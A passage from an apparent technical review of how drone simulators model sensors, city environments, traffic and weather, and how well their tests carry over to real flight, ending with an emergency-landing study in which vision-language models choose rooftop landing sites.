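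Later versions let developers change the noise without replacing the basic model. According to the BYU MAGICC Lab's *airsim settings*, a university guide that postdates the 2017 sensor list, AirSim takes continuous noise and drift parameters, so developers have to convert the scatter they measure between individual readings. At 1,000 readings a second, they would divide it by √1000, so they would enter a scatter of 3.1 metres per second squared as about 0.1. Without the conversion, the simulated sensor would be some 32 times too noisy. Even with the right value, the simulated noise is random, whereas real vibration has a rhythm and changes with motor speed. The added noise therefore tests whether the autopilot tolerates poor readings, but not whether its filter suits the airframe.

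The simulated barometer and magnetometer matched the real ones better in 2017, but the tests were easier. Shah and colleagues repeatedly raised the barometer from the ground to 178 centimetres, and the simulated and real signals looked alike apart from a small rise that they traced to a change in temperature. For the magnetometer, they turned the drone on the ground in four steps of 90 degrees. Neither test involved flight, during which the currents that drive the motors create magnetic fields and air rushing past the barometer changes the pressure. At 10 metres per second, the full pressure of the oncoming air is about 61 pascals, which a barometer would register as a height change of 5 metres if its housing did not shield it at all.

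### GPS between buildings

Shah and colleagues called their GPS model simplistic and left it out of the sensor comparison. The model delays each position reading, typically by 200 milliseconds, and gradually shrinks the estimated error as the receiver gets a better fix. The delay is useful because a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 2 metres before its position arrives. But the error depends on time, not location, so buildings have no effect on it.

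A real receiver uses the travel time of each satellite's signal to calculate its distance from that satellite. If a building blocks the direct signal from a satellite 30 degrees above the horizon, the receiver may pick up only a reflection from a wall 15 metres away on the other side. The reflected signal travels 2 × 15 × cos 30°, or about 26 metres, farther than the direct path. The receiver combines measurements from several satellites, so the error in its position may be smaller or larger than 26 metres, and it can jump when the drone passes a corner and a satellite comes into view. A sudden jump is a harder test for an autopilot than slow drift because the software has to either accept or reject the new position. Shah and colleagues planned to use ray tracing to simulate how GPS signals weaken near obstacles.

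### Lidar and depth cameras

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflection of laser pulses. A simulator can trace each beam through the scene until it hits a mesh, which gives the exact distance. IAMAI's *Lidar sensor* calls the lidar in Project AirSim an ideal sensor, meaning that every beam that hits an object produces a return and the sensor does not simulate the return's strength. In reality, that strength depends on the material, the angle of the surface and the air.

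An ideal lidar can still miss objects because there are gaps between its beams. Microsoft's *How to Use Lidar in AirSim* gives an example configuration with 16 channels, 10 rotations a second and 100,000 points a second, so each channel takes 625 measurements per rotation. If these are evenly spaced around a full circle, neighbouring beams are about 10 centimetres apart at a distance of 10 metres, and a thin wire can sit between them. AirSim models this kind of miss but doesn't model a beam that hits the wire and fails to return.

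Simulated lidar can treat glass crudely. Cosys-Lab's *How to Use Lidar in AirSim* explains that developers can make glass invisible to lidar by turning off its collisions with Unreal's traced beams. Every beam then passes through, whereas a real window may reflect a beam back to the sensor if it strikes head-on but not if it strikes at an angle. Cosys-AirSim's more detailed lidar, which runs on the graphics processor, can display the material, impact angle and intensity for each point, according to Cosys-Lab's *How to Use GPU Lidar in AirSim*. A simulator would need these quantities to determine which returns go missing.

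Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Flying on Point Clouds with Reinforcement Learning*, encountered missing lidar returns on a real drone. They trained a neural network in their own simulator to steer a small quadrotor by lidar. The simulator copied the scan pattern of a real Livox Mid-360 but returned a perfect distance for every beam. In a cluttered simulated scene with a speed limit of 4 metres per second, the drone succeeded in around 80% of 50 trials. The real drone flew among boxes, trees and wires 10 millimetres thick, but it could not always avoid thin obstacles. They do not give a success rate for the real flights.

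Xu and colleagues suspect two related causes. Some materials reflect the laser poorly, and the real lidar produced many invalid readings even when it faced a plain wall. Their software divides the surroundings into 3,200 directions and keeps the nearest point in each, using the last five scans. A wall produces so many points that the software can still detect it when most are missing, but a wire may produce only one or two, and if those are missing, the direction can look clear. They did not simulate missing returns and repeat the flights, so this explanation remains untested.

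Stereo depth cameras become less accurate with distance. They measure how far each feature shifts between the views from two lenses. For a focal length of f pixels and lenses a distance B apart, a shift of d pixels gives a distance Z = f · B / d. A small matching error Δd therefore causes a distance error of roughly Z² · Δd / (f · B). With a focal length of 400 pixels, lenses 10 centimetres apart and a matching error of half a pixel, the distance is wrong by about 5 centimetres at 2 metres and by 1.25 metres at 10 metres. A simulator that reads depth directly from the scene does not reproduce this error.

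In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Decision-Making for Cooperative UAVs*, Hickling, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a guidance network in AirSim with Unreal 4 and flew it on two real quadrotors indoors. The real depth camera, an Intel RealSense D455f, produced noisy images with "shadows", blind areas visible to only one of its two lenses. Glass and netting left gaps in the depth data that the training had not prepared the network for, though the team did not count these gaps. They found it difficult to make the training scenes more realistic because AirSim needs each texture adapted before it works properly in depth images.

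To fix this, they built the forward depth image from a 16-line lidar instead. The image was sharper and had fewer blind areas, but it covered only the middle of a wall because the lidar had a narrow vertical view. They still used a second depth camera to measure height, and took the median of five areas of its image because single values fluctuated widely.

### Detectors on synthetic and real images

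In a safety test, the drone's software should make the same mistakes on a simulated image as on a real one. People can't reliably judge this by how photorealistic the image looks. A person may not notice a slightly wrong texture that triggers false detections throughout a scene, and a detector may work normally on an image that looks like a cartoon. The only way to find out is to run the same software on simulated and real images.

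Barbato, Caligiuri and Zanuttigh (2025) did this in *FlyAwareV2* for a network that labels every pixel as building, road, vehicle, vegetation or person. They trained it on images from a collection of about 288,000 frames, made with a modified CARLA and Unreal 4, and tested it on synthetic images and 200 labelled real frames. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it is the area where the network's labels and the correct labels agree, divided by the total area that either covers. These values are averaged over the classes, and a perfect score is 100%.

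| Training images | Synthetic mIoU | Real mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, all heights | 64.5% | 42.3% |
| Colour, 20 m only | 50.3% | 44.5% |
| Colour, 50 m only | 56.7% | 37.2% |
| Colour, 80 m only | 50.5% | 29.4% |
| Depth only | 82.3% | 17.0% |
| Colour and depth, combined at input | 80.0% | 47.8% |
| Colour and depth, combined at output | 82.8% | 25.6% |

Scores on synthetic images were a poor guide to which design works best on real ones. Combining colour and depth at the output scored highest on synthetic images but did much worse than colour alone on real ones. Among the networks trained at a single height, the one trained at 50 metres scored highest在 synthetic images, while the one trained at 20 metres scored highest on real images. Barbato and colleagues note that the height result depends on the heights of their real photographs, so part of the gap comes from a mismatch in viewpoint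 rather than rendering quality.

*Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection* (2026) attributes the gap in CARLA images to a lack of photorealism. The depth results suggest that this explains at most part of the gap. Depth images contain no colours, textures or lighting, yet the network that used only depth lost far more than the one that used colour. However, the real photographs came without depth, so Barbato and colleagues estimated it with an AI model called Marigold. The 17.0% therefore reflects Marigold's errors as well as the network's, and a real depth camera would produce different errors.

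The network trained in all conditions scored 72.1% on synthetic daytime images and 49.7% on real ones. Its scores on synthetic and real images were 55.0% and 23.4% at night, and 61.6% and 38.4% in fog. But the "real" night, rain and fog images were daytime photographs altered with software, so those scores don't measure how well the network handles real darkness or bad weather. When Barbato and colleagues adapted the network with unlabelled real images, its overall real score rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

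The gap also depends heavily on which real images a tester picks. *Coarse-to-Fine Hierarchical Alignment for UAV-based Human Detection using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the mean average precision (mAP) of person detectors trained on synthetic images and tested on four sets of real aerial images. The scores were 64.6, 47.8, 25.2 and 18.6 out of 100. mAP rewards a detector for finding more objects and penalises false detections. Here a detection counts if the overlap between its box and the correct box is at least half of their combined area. *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025) describes mAP as a common measure of the simulation gap, but a score on one real dataset is a poor guide to the score on another.

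In *SimD3*, Pandat, Muvva and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread for software that detects other drones. They rendered 178,639 images with Cosys-AirSim and Unreal 5, including birds as distractions, and trained a standard detector, YOLOv5m, on part of them. It scored 96.1 on 6,461 synthetic validation images. After training on both synthetic and real images, it scored 64.5 on the dataset that supplied the real training images, and 19.2 and 23.2 on two real datasets not used in training. A modified detector scored 97.5 on synthetic images and 82.3, 21.8 and 37.9 on the same three real datasets. Because the training images changed between the synthetic and real tests, the difference in scores does not isolate the gap between simulation and reality. The paper gives no score on real images for a detector trained only on synthetic ones, which could well be lower.

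Lenhard and colleagues isolated the effect of simulated weather by rendering the same scenes in clear and bad conditions. They trained seven detectors on 140,038 synthetic and 7,800 real images, none with simulated bad weather. Simulated snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while false alarms hardly changed. Adding 55,187 training images of varied weather and seasons raised mAP on one real dataset by 12.7 points on average. Some of that gain may come from having more images, because replacing ordinary synthetic images with weather images brought no consistent benefit on the larger public datasets. Lenhard and colleagues had little real footage of drones in bad weather, so they could not check whether real snow hides drones as often as simulated snow does.

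Missing an object in one image does not necessarily cause a crash. A drone that flies towards a lamp post for two seconds may take 60 images of it. If the detector had an independent 50% chance of missing the post in each image, it would almost never miss all 60. But fog, dirt or glare can hide the post in many images in a row. To predict crashes, a simulator has to reproduce how long misses last as well as how often they occur, and an average score over separate images doesn't measure how long they last.

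Generated images are now an alternative to rendered ones. *WorldUAV* (2026) describes a method that uses a world model (a generative AI system that has learned how scenes look and change) to add drones to real video backgrounds. Detectors trained on its output scored higher than those trained on the same number of images from SynDroneVision, an earlier dataset that Lenhard and colleagues rendered with Colosseum. The SynDroneVision images also differed more visibly from real ones in texture and lighting.

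Images that work well for training a vision system may still be poor for testing one. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared how eight existing vision systems performed on real and AI-generated aerial images, without retraining them. Four searched for road debris in 76 real and 200 synthetic images. The other four searched for vehicles and pedestrians in 1,610 real and 446 synthetic images. The debris scores are F1, which balances missed objects against false detections. The traffic scores are average precision under a strict rule for how closely predicted boxes must overlap the labelled ones.

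| System | Task | Real score | Synthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Debris | 74.2 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Debris | 54.2 | 44.3 |
| LocateAnything-3B | Debris | 51.8 | 39.5 |
| Rex-Omni | Debris | 46.7 | 26.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | Traffic | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| RF-DETR | Traffic | 19.1 | 39.1 |
| YOLO11m | Traffic | 19.0 | 31.4 |
| YOLOv8m | Traffic | 18.3 | 31.2 |

The synthetic debris images were harder than the real ones, while the synthetic traffic images were easier. The systems ranked in the same order on real and synthetic debris images, although only Gemini's lead was statistically clear. On traffic images, Faster R-CNN ranked first on the real set but last on the synthetic one. The real traffic scores are so close that their order could be partly chance, but Faster R-CNN's deficit of nearly 13 points on the synthetic images is much larger than the gaps between the real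 scores.

The debris results also show that images can look realistic and still misrepresent how a detector performs. An AI model and then a human reviewer had rejected images with obvious flaws, but Rex-Omni still made 10.2 false detections per synthetic image, compared with 1.9 per real one. It found about as many pieces of debris in each. An engineer who relied on the synthetic images would expect about five times as many false detections as Rex-Omni makes on real images.

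Zhi and colleagues found far too few small objects in the collection behind the traffic test. In matching real images, a quarter of the objects fell below a certain size, but in synthetic scenes of illegal fishing, illegal parking and water rescue, only about 1% or less did. Small objects are often distant ones, which a drone at speed has to detect early enough to turn. The shortage may therefore have made the test easier, though the study does not establish that it did.

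## Building a city with traffic, weather and clutter

A virtual city contains only what its makers modelled or their cameras captured. If they left out a power line, no simulated drone can hit it, however many flights a tester runs. Nor can the tests show how a drone responds to a pedestrian who steps back as it lands, or to a gust that arrives with the rain, unless the simulator includes those events.

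### Making the map

Artists can model a city by hand, down to the kerbs and window frames. The surfaces look right from close up, and developers can label every object exactly. The best-known example for Unreal 5 is City Sample, which Epic Games made to demonstrate the engine's rendering. Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Drones that Think on their Feet*, used it with Cosys-AirSim for emergency-landing trials because it has realistic rooftops, moving cars and pedestrians, and adjustable weather and lighting. But City Sample is not a copy of a real place, so no exactly matching real flight can show whether a crash there was a false alarm.

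Procedural generation uses rules to replace much of the manual work. A program lays out streets, divides the blocks into plots and fills each plot with a building assembled from ready-made parts. City Sample uses rules to assemble parts made by artists. A new random seed produces a new city, so developers can check that their software isn't tuned to just one map. However, the program only generates objects covered by its rules, so without a rule for stringing cables between buildings, no generated city will have them.

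Developers can recreate a real place starting from map data. The simplest method stretches building outlines upwards into boxes, which puts walls in roughly the right places but omits balconies and roof equipment. Photogrammetry captures more detail. An aircraft photographs the district from several angles, and software matches points between overlapping photographs, calculates the points' 3D positions and builds a textured mesh.

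*RflyUT-Sim* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone traffic simulator that uses such a map of a district in Xiamen, China. The researchers report that these maps are accurate to within 0.3 metres horizontally and 0.8 metres vertically. A drone following a route planned one metre above a roof on the map might therefore clear the real roof by only 20 centimetres. The error matters less if the drone measures its distance to the roof with its own sensors.

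Photogrammetry reconstructs thin, shiny or moving things poorly. If each pixel in the survey photographs covers 3 centimetres, a 1-centimetre cable is hard to match from one photograph to another, and the software will probably leave it out. Parked cars can fuse with the road into solid lumps. Shadows from the day of the survey may also stay on the walls, wherever the simulated sun is.

### Wires, cranes and rooftop equipment

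Small hazards are missing from simulated cities for different reasons. Wires are hard to capture and draw. Cranes come and go within months, so even an accurate survey is soon out of date. Game artists have little reason to put objects on roofs that players on the street never see. Ortiz and colleagues had to add air-conditioning units to some clear roofs in City Sample before they could use those roofs to test whether a drone would avoid clutter.

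An object can also be visible without being solid. Unreal stores the shape it draws separately from the shape it uses to detect collisions, and game artists often give leaves and cables no collision shape to save computing time. The camera then shows the cable, but the drone flies through it and the test oracle records a pass. A lidar model that traces beams against collision shapes also misses the cable. It is just as easy to make a collision shape too large. If a tower crane's collision shape is one big box, a drone can collide with it in the empty space under the crane's arm.

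Developers can check for some of these gaps. Cosys-Lab documents a command that lists every object in the scene and can filter the list by name, so a tester can search for "crane" or "wire" if the artists gave objects descriptive names. Project AirSim can divide the scene into small cubes and report which are occupied, according to IAMAI Simulations' *API Overview*. A tester could compare that grid with a survey of a real street. But with cubes one metre wide, a cable appears as thick as a wall, so a planner that used the grid as its map would avoid cables that a real lidar might never detect.

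### How cars and pedestrians move

Simulated cars usually follow a lane graph, a network of points along the middle of each lane, with links showing which points a car can drive to next. The links branch at junctions, and each car picks a branch to follow. It steers towards the next point and sets its speed by the speed limit, the traffic lights and the gap to the car in front. At 50 kilometres an hour, a two-second gap is about 28 metres. Simulated pedestrians typically get a map of the surfaces they may walk on, a destination and a rule for steering around one another.

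In the City Sample trials, cars drove onto a stretch of road that the drone had chosen as a landing site while the drone was still on its way there, which couldn't happen in a static city.

To save computing time, simulators often create cars near the viewer and delete them once they are far away. This works well for a driver at street level, who can't see past the next few buildings. A drone at 100 metres can see over the roofs into streets several hundred metres away, where traffic may be missing or appear suddenly. The simulator can also cause a false alarm by creating a car directly under a landing drone, or may hide a failure by deleting a car that was about to reach the landing site.

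Random traffic also makes a crash hard to reproduce. Testers need to record the random seed so that, after they change the drone's code, the same cars reach the same junction at the same moment. Even then, small timing differences can build up over a flight.

AirSim itself has no road traffic or pedestrians, as the comparison of simulators in *CARLA-AIR* (Zeng, Wen and Zhang, 2026) shows. A developer can imitate a car by repeatedly setting an object's position. According to AirSim's documentation, the command's "teleport" option moves the object through anything in its way, so a car moved with it could drive through the drone without hitting it.

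### Whether traffic reacts to the drone

Simulated pedestrians and drivers react only to what their programs check for. Zeng and colleagues' simulator, CARLA-Air, combines AirSim's drones with CARLA's cars and pedestrians. They describe its traffic as obeying rules and its pedestrians as "socially-aware", but they don't say whether either reacts to a drone. CARLA probably has no code for reacting to drones specifically, because none of its source files refers to the drone's components, but a general check for nearby objects might still detect one. The programming guides for AirSim, Cosys-AirSim and Project AirSim describe no traffic that could react, and Ortiz and colleagues report no reaction in City Sample. A tester can check whether cars react by hovering the drone at windscreen height in a lane and watching whether the next car brakes.

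If simulated pedestrians don't react to the drone, a test can be too harsh or too lenient. Suppose a drone descends the last 5 metres at half a metre per second. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 metres in the 10 seconds this takes, so anyone within 14 metres could be under the drone when it lands. The test is too harsh when a simulated pedestrian walks into the drone where most real people would stop or step aside. But some real people would come closer to film it, and a child might try to grab it, so a test that leaves out this behaviour may be too lenient.

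A real driver may brake hard for a low-flying drone and cause two cars to collide without anything touching the drone. Simulated drivers who ignore the drone never do this, and an oracle that counts only the drone's own collisions would not detect the crash even if they did. To test for such accidents, a developer has to program the reactions, and would need footage of real drivers and pedestrians near drones to make them believable.

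### What the weather settings change

AirSim offers eight weather effects: rain, snow, dust, fog, falling leaves, and wet, snowy or leaf-covered roads. All are off by default. Each has a strength from 0 to 1 with no physical unit, so a rain setting of 0.25 doesn't correspond to a stated rainfall rate. The three road effects require adding suitable materials to the scene. A separate command sets the wind in metres per second. Cosys-Lab documents the same eight effects and separate wind command.

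IAMAI Simulations lists Project AirSim's rain, snow, leaves, dust and fog under the heading "Weather Visual Effects". Its *Environment Objects Configuration Settings* describes smoke and fire as separate particle effects that add realism without taking part in the simulation's core tasks. Smoke can therefore hide a building from the camera, but the hot air above a fire doesn't lift or shake the drone.

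| Simulator | Effect of rain, snow and fog on lidar | Effect on flight | Effect on battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirSim | None documented | None; wind is separate | No battery commands in the guide |
| Cosys-AirSim | Rain can weaken the signal of one lidar type | None; wind is separate | No battery commands in the guide |
| Project AirSim | None documented | None documented; wind is separate | Battery is separate, with no documented link to weather |

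Cosys-AirSim's lidar that runs on the graphics processor is the exception in the table. Its settings convert rain strength into millimetres per hour, up to 70 in Cosys-Lab's example, and include two constants, A and B, for calculating how much light the rain removes. In the usual formula, the loss per metre is α = A · R^B, where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour, and the share of light that survives the trip to an object z metres away and back is e^(−2αz). With the example's values of A = 0.01 and B = 0.6, about 45% of the light survives the round trip to an object 10 metres away in rain of 10 millimetres per hour, and about 8% in rain of 70.

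This rain model works only if the developer turns on the signal-strength calculation and supplies a table of surface materials. It may not work on a drone. The guide's opening line describes the sensor as suitable for multirotors, but a note a few lines later restricts it to cars and a camera-only mode. Anyone planning to test a drone's lidar in simulated rain would need to check first that it works in their version.

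Besides weakening the lidar signal, rain can create false echoes. A drop close to the sensor can reflect enough light to register as an object, according to The Engineer's *heavy rain hinders lidar sensors*. A drone might then swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. The Cosys-AirSim settings cover the loss of light but not these false echoes.

Other simulators have similar gaps. In monoDrive, which also uses Unreal, heavier rain weakens the lidar signal, but the documented effect of wind is swaying trees and foliage. Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods still produce unrealistic lidar data in bad weather. They trained a neural network, with physical rules for how the signal fades, to imitate lidar recordings from real snow and rain. Its output came close to the real patterns of signal strength. The recordings came from driving datasets, but a drone's lidar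 scans through rain from different heights and angles.

### A storm that doesn't move the drone

Suppose a tester sets AirSim's rain and road wetness to 1 and its fog to 0.5, then moves the sun close to the horizon. Rain streams past the camera, and fog hides the far end of the street. The 1.5-kilogram drone from the earlier wind examples, holding its position by GPS, still hovers level as it would on a clear day, because the tester hasn't set any wind.

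Another command sets a wind of 20 metres per second, and this drone has to tilt about 18 degrees to hold its position. If the tester then switches off the rain and fog, the street looks calm and sunny, but the drone still tilts 18 degrees.

Leaving out the force of the raindrops does little harm. Rain of 70 millimetres per hour drops about 0.02 kilograms of water on each square metre every second. If the drops fall at 9 metres per second onto a drone with an area of 0.1 square metres, they push it down with about 0.02 newtons, or 0.1% of its weight. Water in a motor or on the lens, snow on the propellers, or a battery weakened by cold could matter much more, but turning up the simulator's rain or snow doesn't reproduce any of these effects.

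A drone that steers by camera may fly differently in the simulated storm because its software has to work with a worse image. If it passes, the tester has learned something about its perception software but nothing about its stability in strong wind. A useful storm scenario needs both rain and wind settings, and real weather records can show which combinations occur. A program that chooses conditions automatically needs the same information, or it will run many flights in storms that never happen.

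### Joining drones to road traffic in CARLA-Air

Driving simulators have traffic but no drones, and most drone simulators have no traffic. Two simulators can run side by side and exchange messages, but each renders its own copy of the city, and the copies can fall out of sync. Zeng and colleagues instead run CARLA and AirSim in a single Unreal process, so a drone's camera and a car's camera show the same street at the same moment.

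Combining CARLA and AirSim was difficult because Unreal Engine 4 allows each world only one game mode, the component that sets it up and runs it. CARLA's game mode starts the traffic and weather, while AirSim's loads the drone, so choosing one would normally leave out most of the other simulator. CARLA's parts depend too heavily on its game mode to be moved, but AirSim's flight code sits in an ordinary object that Unreal can add at any time. Zeng and colleagues therefore wrote a new game mode that inherits everything from CARLA's, then adds the drone once the city is running. They changed about 35 lines of CARLA's code and wrote about 1,400 new ones.

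Existing programs for either simulator should still work, because CARLA-Air keeps both sets of commands. One script can get a car's position from CARLA and send AirSim's drone after it. The script has to convert the coordinates, since CARLA measures height upwards in centimetres and AirSim measures it downwards in metres. A car roof at +150 cm in Unreal's coordinates is at −1.5 m in the drone's, if both use the same origin.

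Zeng and colleagues measured the speed on a workstation with an NVIDIA RTX A4000 graphics card, using a detailed CARLA map called Town10HD. Most rows in the table below are each based on 2,000 frames, and the last row is based on 1,000.

| Workload | Frames per second | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA alone: 3 cars, 2 pedestrians, 8 sensors | 28.4 | 35 ms |
| AirSim alone: 1 drone, 8 sensors | 44.7 | 22 ms |
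| CARLA-Air: empty city, no sensors | 60.0 | 17 ms |
| CARLA-Air: 3 cars, 2 pedestrians, 8 sensors | 26.3 | 38 ms |
| CARLA-Air: the same plus 1 drone | 19.8 | 51 ms |
| CARLA-Air: 8 cars, 1 drone, 1 high-resolution camera | 20.1 | 50 ms |
| CARLA-Air: 30 cars, 10 pedestrians, 12 air and ground sensors, saving to disk | 17.1 | 58 ms |

Adding one drone adds about 12 milliseconds to each frame, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to its physics engine. They also conclude that drawing images takes more time than moving cars, because the run with eight cars was as fast as the one with three. That comparison is weak, since the run with eight cars also had no pedestrians and only one camera instead of eight sensors. The simulator was stable in a three-hour run, during which Zeng and colleagues created and removed the vehicles and sensors 357 times without the software crashing.

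The streets in these tests had less traffic than a real city centre. Zeng and colleagues have validated CARLA-Air for one or two drones over moderate traffic, and they list dense traffic as a goal. They also plan to synchronise the two physics engines better. AirSim's physics engine runs on its own thread and takes about 50 steps per frame, so the point where a drone and a car meet may differ slightly between two runs of the same scenario.

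In one demonstration, a drone landed on the roof of a moving car. It started about 12 metres up and touched down about 20 seconds later, within half a metre of its target. The task was much easier than it would be outdoors, because the landing program read the car's exact position from the simulator. The drone also flew on AirSim's built-in autopilot, simple_flight, which has no state estimator and uses the drone's true position and speed, according to AirSim's documentation. A drone that had to find the car by camera and its own position by GPS could easily miss the roof.

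The weather test was similarly undemanding. The team ran through CARLA's 14 weather presets and checked that the average brightness of the drone's image changed by more than 5% whenever the lighting changed significantly. This confirms that the weather reaches the drone's camera, but not that the fog looks realistic. CARLA's weather settings also include wind intensity, as listed in Docs.rs' *carla 0.14.1*, and AirSim has its own wind command. Zeng and colleagues describe no link between the two, so a windy CARLA preset may not push the drone.

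### Air traffic in RflyUT-Sim

RflyUT-Sim models air traffic in a city where many companies fly drones at once, whereas CARLA-Air models traffic on the ground. Li and colleagues built RflyUT-Sim on Unreal Engine 5, and it uses either AirSim or another simulator, RflySim, to calculate how the drones fly.

Its airspace works much like a lane graph for cars. Drones take off and land at airports, travel along airways and change from one airway to another at nodes. One program approves flight plans, enforces no-fly zones and monitors the flights. Another plans routes, schedules take-offs and landings, and keeps the drones apart. Users can replace either program with their own, so they can test the traffic system instead of the drone.

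Testers can also use RflyUT-Sim to close part of the airspace, add strong wind or a flying obstacle, break a propeller, or delay or drop radio messages. These problems matter more in traffic than for a drone flying alone. A drone flying at 10 metres per second overshoots a node by 30 metres if the message telling it to wait there arrives three seconds late. Developers can also connect a real autopilot board and fly its simulated drone among purely virtual ones, which is a form of hardware-in-the-loop testing.

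In their main demonstration, Li and colleagues gave 100 quadcopters delivery missions on a network of 13 airports, 45 nodes and 67 two-way airways. All 100 finished without a collision. This is encouraging for the software, but it is a single demonstration, and Li and colleagues mention no injected faults. The airways were 120 metres up, above most wires and trees, so the flights along them tested the spacing between drones much more than their ability to cope with a city.

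In a second demonstration on the Xiamen map, one drone flew lower, at 18 metres, and used lidar to avoid obstacles on four sections of its route. It hit nothing, but its simulated lidar turned 100 times a second, while common spinning lidars turn 5 to 20 times, so it received new measurements much more often than most real drones would. The lidar's vertical view was narrow, from 5 degrees below the horizontal to 5 degrees above. At a distance of 10 metres this covers a band about 1.7 metres high, and the drone would not detect a branch just above that band until it climbed.

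### Trading detail against numbers and speed

For each frame, the computer has to draw an image for each camera, move the cars and people, and calculate the drones' flight. Some of this work runs in parallel, so the slowest part largely determines how long the frame takes. Adding cars to a street may have almost no effect on speed while the graphics card is the bottleneck, but slow the simulation once the main processor becomes the bottleneck.

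Li and colleagues report that RflyUT-Sim runs at 30 or more frames per second with 100 drones, compared with about 20 for CARLA-Air with one drone. These results are not directly comparable because the two teams used different maps and sensors, and Li and colleagues do not say how many of the 100 drones had a working camera. If all of them did, the computer would have to draw at least 3,000 images a second.

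A software-in-the-loop test can still be accurate when the graphics are slow, because the simulated clock can be paused until each frame is ready. If each frame advances the city by a sixtieth of a second and the computer renders 20 frames a second, the simulation runs at a third of real speed. A thousand ten-minute flights then take 500 hours instead of 167. Hardware-in-the-loop tests can't pause the clock this way, so developers have to simplify the scene or buy a faster computer.

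Pausing the clock can also hide a fault. AirSim lets a program pause the simulation, do a long calculation, send a command and then resume. If the planner needs two seconds to choose a path, a real drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 20 metres in that time, while the simulated drone and the traffic around it stay still. To test the planner fairly, the tester has to let the simulation run for as long as the calculation would take on the drone's companion computer.

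Splitting the tests is often better than simulating everything at once. A test of whether 100 drones can share an airway depends on their routes, speeds and radio messages, and needs hardly any graphics. IAMAI Simulations documents a way to run Project AirSim with image rendering switched off, on a computer without a graphics card. A test of whether one drone can spot a cable at dusk needs a detailed street and an accurate camera, but no other drones and perhaps no cars. Some hazards, such as landing on a busy road in gusty rain, need several parts simulated together. A tester can then keep the few streets around the landing site detailed and leave the rest of the city as plain boxes, as long as the drone's cameras can't see that far.

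## An emergency-landing study in a simulated city

Ortiz and colleagues combined most of these parts in one test. A drone flying over City Sample has to land at once when an alarm signals a problem, such as a faked GPS signal or a failed sensor. Conventional recovery software steers to a safe spot that engineers picked beforehand, but that spot may no longer be safe if, for example, a van has parked there. In this study, a vision-language model, an AI system that takes in images and text and replies in text, picks the spot during the flight. Cosys-AirSim simulated the drone, and the study included no real flights.

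### From alarm to touchdown

The drone carries an ordinary colour camera that points straight down. Depth Anything V2, a compact neural network, estimates from a single image how far away each pixel is. The software then looks for areas where that distance hardly changes from one pixel to the next. It removes specks of noise, discards areas that are too small and crops an image of each remaining area. If it finds no flat area, it divides the whole image into quarters so that the language model can at least suggest a direction to fly.

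A road can be as flat as a roof, so the next step depends on recognising the type of surface. The model receives up to five cut-outs and ranks them from most to least suitable, with reasons. Its instructions require a site to be flat and clear of people and obstructions such as cars or air ducts. They also forbid it to refuse, so if no site is perfectly safe, it must name the least risky one.

The drone needs a position in metres, and the model's answer is only a picture. The software therefore takes the pixel at the centre of the winning cut-out and finds the lidar point that appears at that pixel or nearest to it. A lidar point x metres to one side of the drone and z metres below it appears in the image at

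u = x · f / z + c

where f is again the focal length in pixels and c is the centre of the image. With a focal length of 400, a roof that appears 100 pixels to the right of centre and lies 40 metres below is 100 × 40 / 400, or 10 metres, to the drone's right. The software uses the drone's heading to turn this into map coordinates, and the drone flies there without changing height.

When the drone is above the site, the model receives a close-up image and returns a yes or no. If the answer is no, the software starts again with a new depth map. Otherwise, the drone descends part of the way and the process repeats from the lower height. Once the drone is within 5 metres of the surface, it lands without another check, although a pedestrian could still walk underneath.

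The model never controls the motors. Ortiz and colleagues considered letting it make every decision from raw images but rejected this as too risky, because such models can invent objects, contradict themselves or answer late. All three problems occurred in the trials, but a conventional controller kept the drone steady when they did.

### Two prepared scenes

Each prepared scene shows two rooftops, one clear and one cluttered with rubble or air-conditioning units. The team first tested the parts separately, with 20 runs each. The flat-surface detector's box had an overlap score of 87% with the correct box in the first scene and 60% in the second. The drone stopped an average of 0.8 metres from its target in the first scene and 1.1 metres in the second. In the table below, a ranking is correct if the model ranked the clear roof higher, and a confirmation is correct if the model then approved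 that roof.

| Model | Ranking, scene 1 | Ranking, scene 2 | Confirmation, scene 1 | Confirmation, scene 2 | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25.8 s |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 95% | 75% | 15.2 s |
| GPT-5-nano | 20% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 16.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.8 s |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 20% | 7.2 s |
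| InternVL 2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8.6 s |

GPT-5-nano often rejected good roofs because the tiles looked "shingled" or "uneven", and Mistral mistook roofs for brick or stone walls. Small changes to the picture also affected the results. In the first scene, InternVL picked the clear roof in every run when the cut-out included a 30% margin of surroundings but in no run when the margin was 40%, so testing only the smaller margin would not have revealed the failure.

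The team then ran the whole procedure from alarm to touchdown. GPT-5 landed safely every time, GPT-5-mini in over 90% of runs and Gemini in at least 80%. Mistral did worst, with many landings on roads in the second scene. The team left InternVL out of this test because of hardware limits.

Every run in a scene started from the same position, so 20 successes show that a model handles one view consistently but are much weaker evidence of how it would handle 20 different roofs. The instructions may also have been fitted a little too closely to these scenes. They tell the model not to reject a surface just because it might be a shingled roof, which is the mistake GPT-5-nano kept making. If the team added that line after seeing such mistakes, the models were partly tested on cases that the team had already used to improve the instructions.

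The team repeated the landings in fog and rain with three of the models, again with 20 runs per condition.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, scene 1 | 100% | 90% | 30% |
| Rain, scene 1 | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Fog, scene 2 | 95% | 100% | 90% |
| Rain, scene 2 | 100% | 100% | 35% |

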